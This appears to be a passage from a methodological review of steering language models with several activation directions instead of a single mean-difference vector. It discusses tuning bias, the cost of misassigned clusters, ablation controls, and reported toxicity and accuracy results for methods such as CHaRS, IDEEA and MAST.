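Steering with several directions involves more settings than steering with δ, which requires choosing only a layer and a strength. CHaRS adds the number of clusters, λ and σ. Abdullaev and colleagues found no clear trend as they varied the number of clusters from 1 to 15. In MAST, using one cluster per question instead of three raised average validation accuracy from 67.7% to 72.3% but lowered accuracy on distance from 43.3% to 26.7%. If researchers choose the best of many settings on the same data they use to evaluate it, its lead may be due to luck, as with the best of several probes.

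Wang and colleagues handled this better when they tested IDEEA on questions that invite common misconceptions. They split the questions into five parts and scored every method on each part after tuning it on the other four. For the method that adds a mean difference at one layer, they searched over layers and strengths. For the method that adds a mean difference within selected attention heads, they searched over the number of heads and strengths. For each input, the version of IDEEA with the highest average score adds the cluster direction closest in angle to the current activation.

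Its average score for truthful and informative answers was 0.752 across six models, compared with 0.709 for whichever mean difference did better in each model. It scored higher in four models and lower in two. A method that applies the same projections to every input beat both versions of IDEEA on two models, so clusters aren't always the best way to improve on δ. Still, these results are fairly good evidence that several directions can outperform a tuned δ, and they qualify Robertson and colleagues' argument that a good single direction usually exists.

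Assigning an input to the wrong cluster can do more harm than averaging. Suppose each input should move along one of four orthogonal subtype directions of length 6, and a method adds the direction it predicts. The correct direction puts the input exactly on target, but a wrong one leaves it 8.5 away, while adding δ leaves it 5.2 away. The method therefore has a lower average squared distance than δ only if it predicts correctly more than 62.5% of the time. With two subtypes, the threshold is 75%.

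Weighting directions for the wrong task can sharply reduce accuracy. An extension of MAST uses a probe to predict the task and then gives more weight to directions that helped on that task. This raised average accuracy in LLaVA to 76.1%, but the probe often misclassified depth questions as distance questions, and accuracy on depth fell from 99.6% to 90.4%. When Chen and colleagues deliberately gave all depth questions the weights for distance, accuracy on them dropped to 12.1%.

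### Testing what the extra directions contribute

A method such as CHaRS differs from a basic δ in several ways at once. It may have a better average direction, push some inputs harder than others, or give different inputs different directions. Only the last requires several directions. Each control in the table removes part of the method.

| Control | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| δ, with as many trials to tune its layer and strength | The method improves on a well-tuned single vector |
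| The method's own average push, added to every input | Varying the push helps |
| δ, with a strength that depends on the input | Varying the direction helps, beyond varying the strength |
| The same cluster directions, assigned to inputs at random | Matching directions to inputs helps |
| Directions from arbitrary regions of activation space | The clusters matter, beyond adapting to location |

As in any steering test, researchers should make these comparisons at equal fluency and score each subtype separately.

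*One Vector or Many?* comes closest to running the second control. It modified CHaRS to use 32 clusters of individual tokens, a small λ and weights that strongly favour the nearest clusters. At a strength of 3, toxicity was 39% lower than with δ in Gemma and 61% lower in Granite. To match this, δ needed a strength of about 3.7 in Gemma and 4.4 in Granite, and its text then had higher perplexity. At a strength of 1, toxicity did not differ significantly. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the lower toxicity in Granite, but only one of them confirmed it in Gemma.

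In the paper's next test, a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters gave almost every token the same push. It left 30% less toxicity than δ in Gemma and 29% less in Granite. A different single direction can therefore account for about three quarters of the gain in Gemma and half of it in Granite. The rest may come from treating tokens differently, but the constant vector wasn't the average push of the 32-cluster method, so a better constant vector might account for more of the gain.
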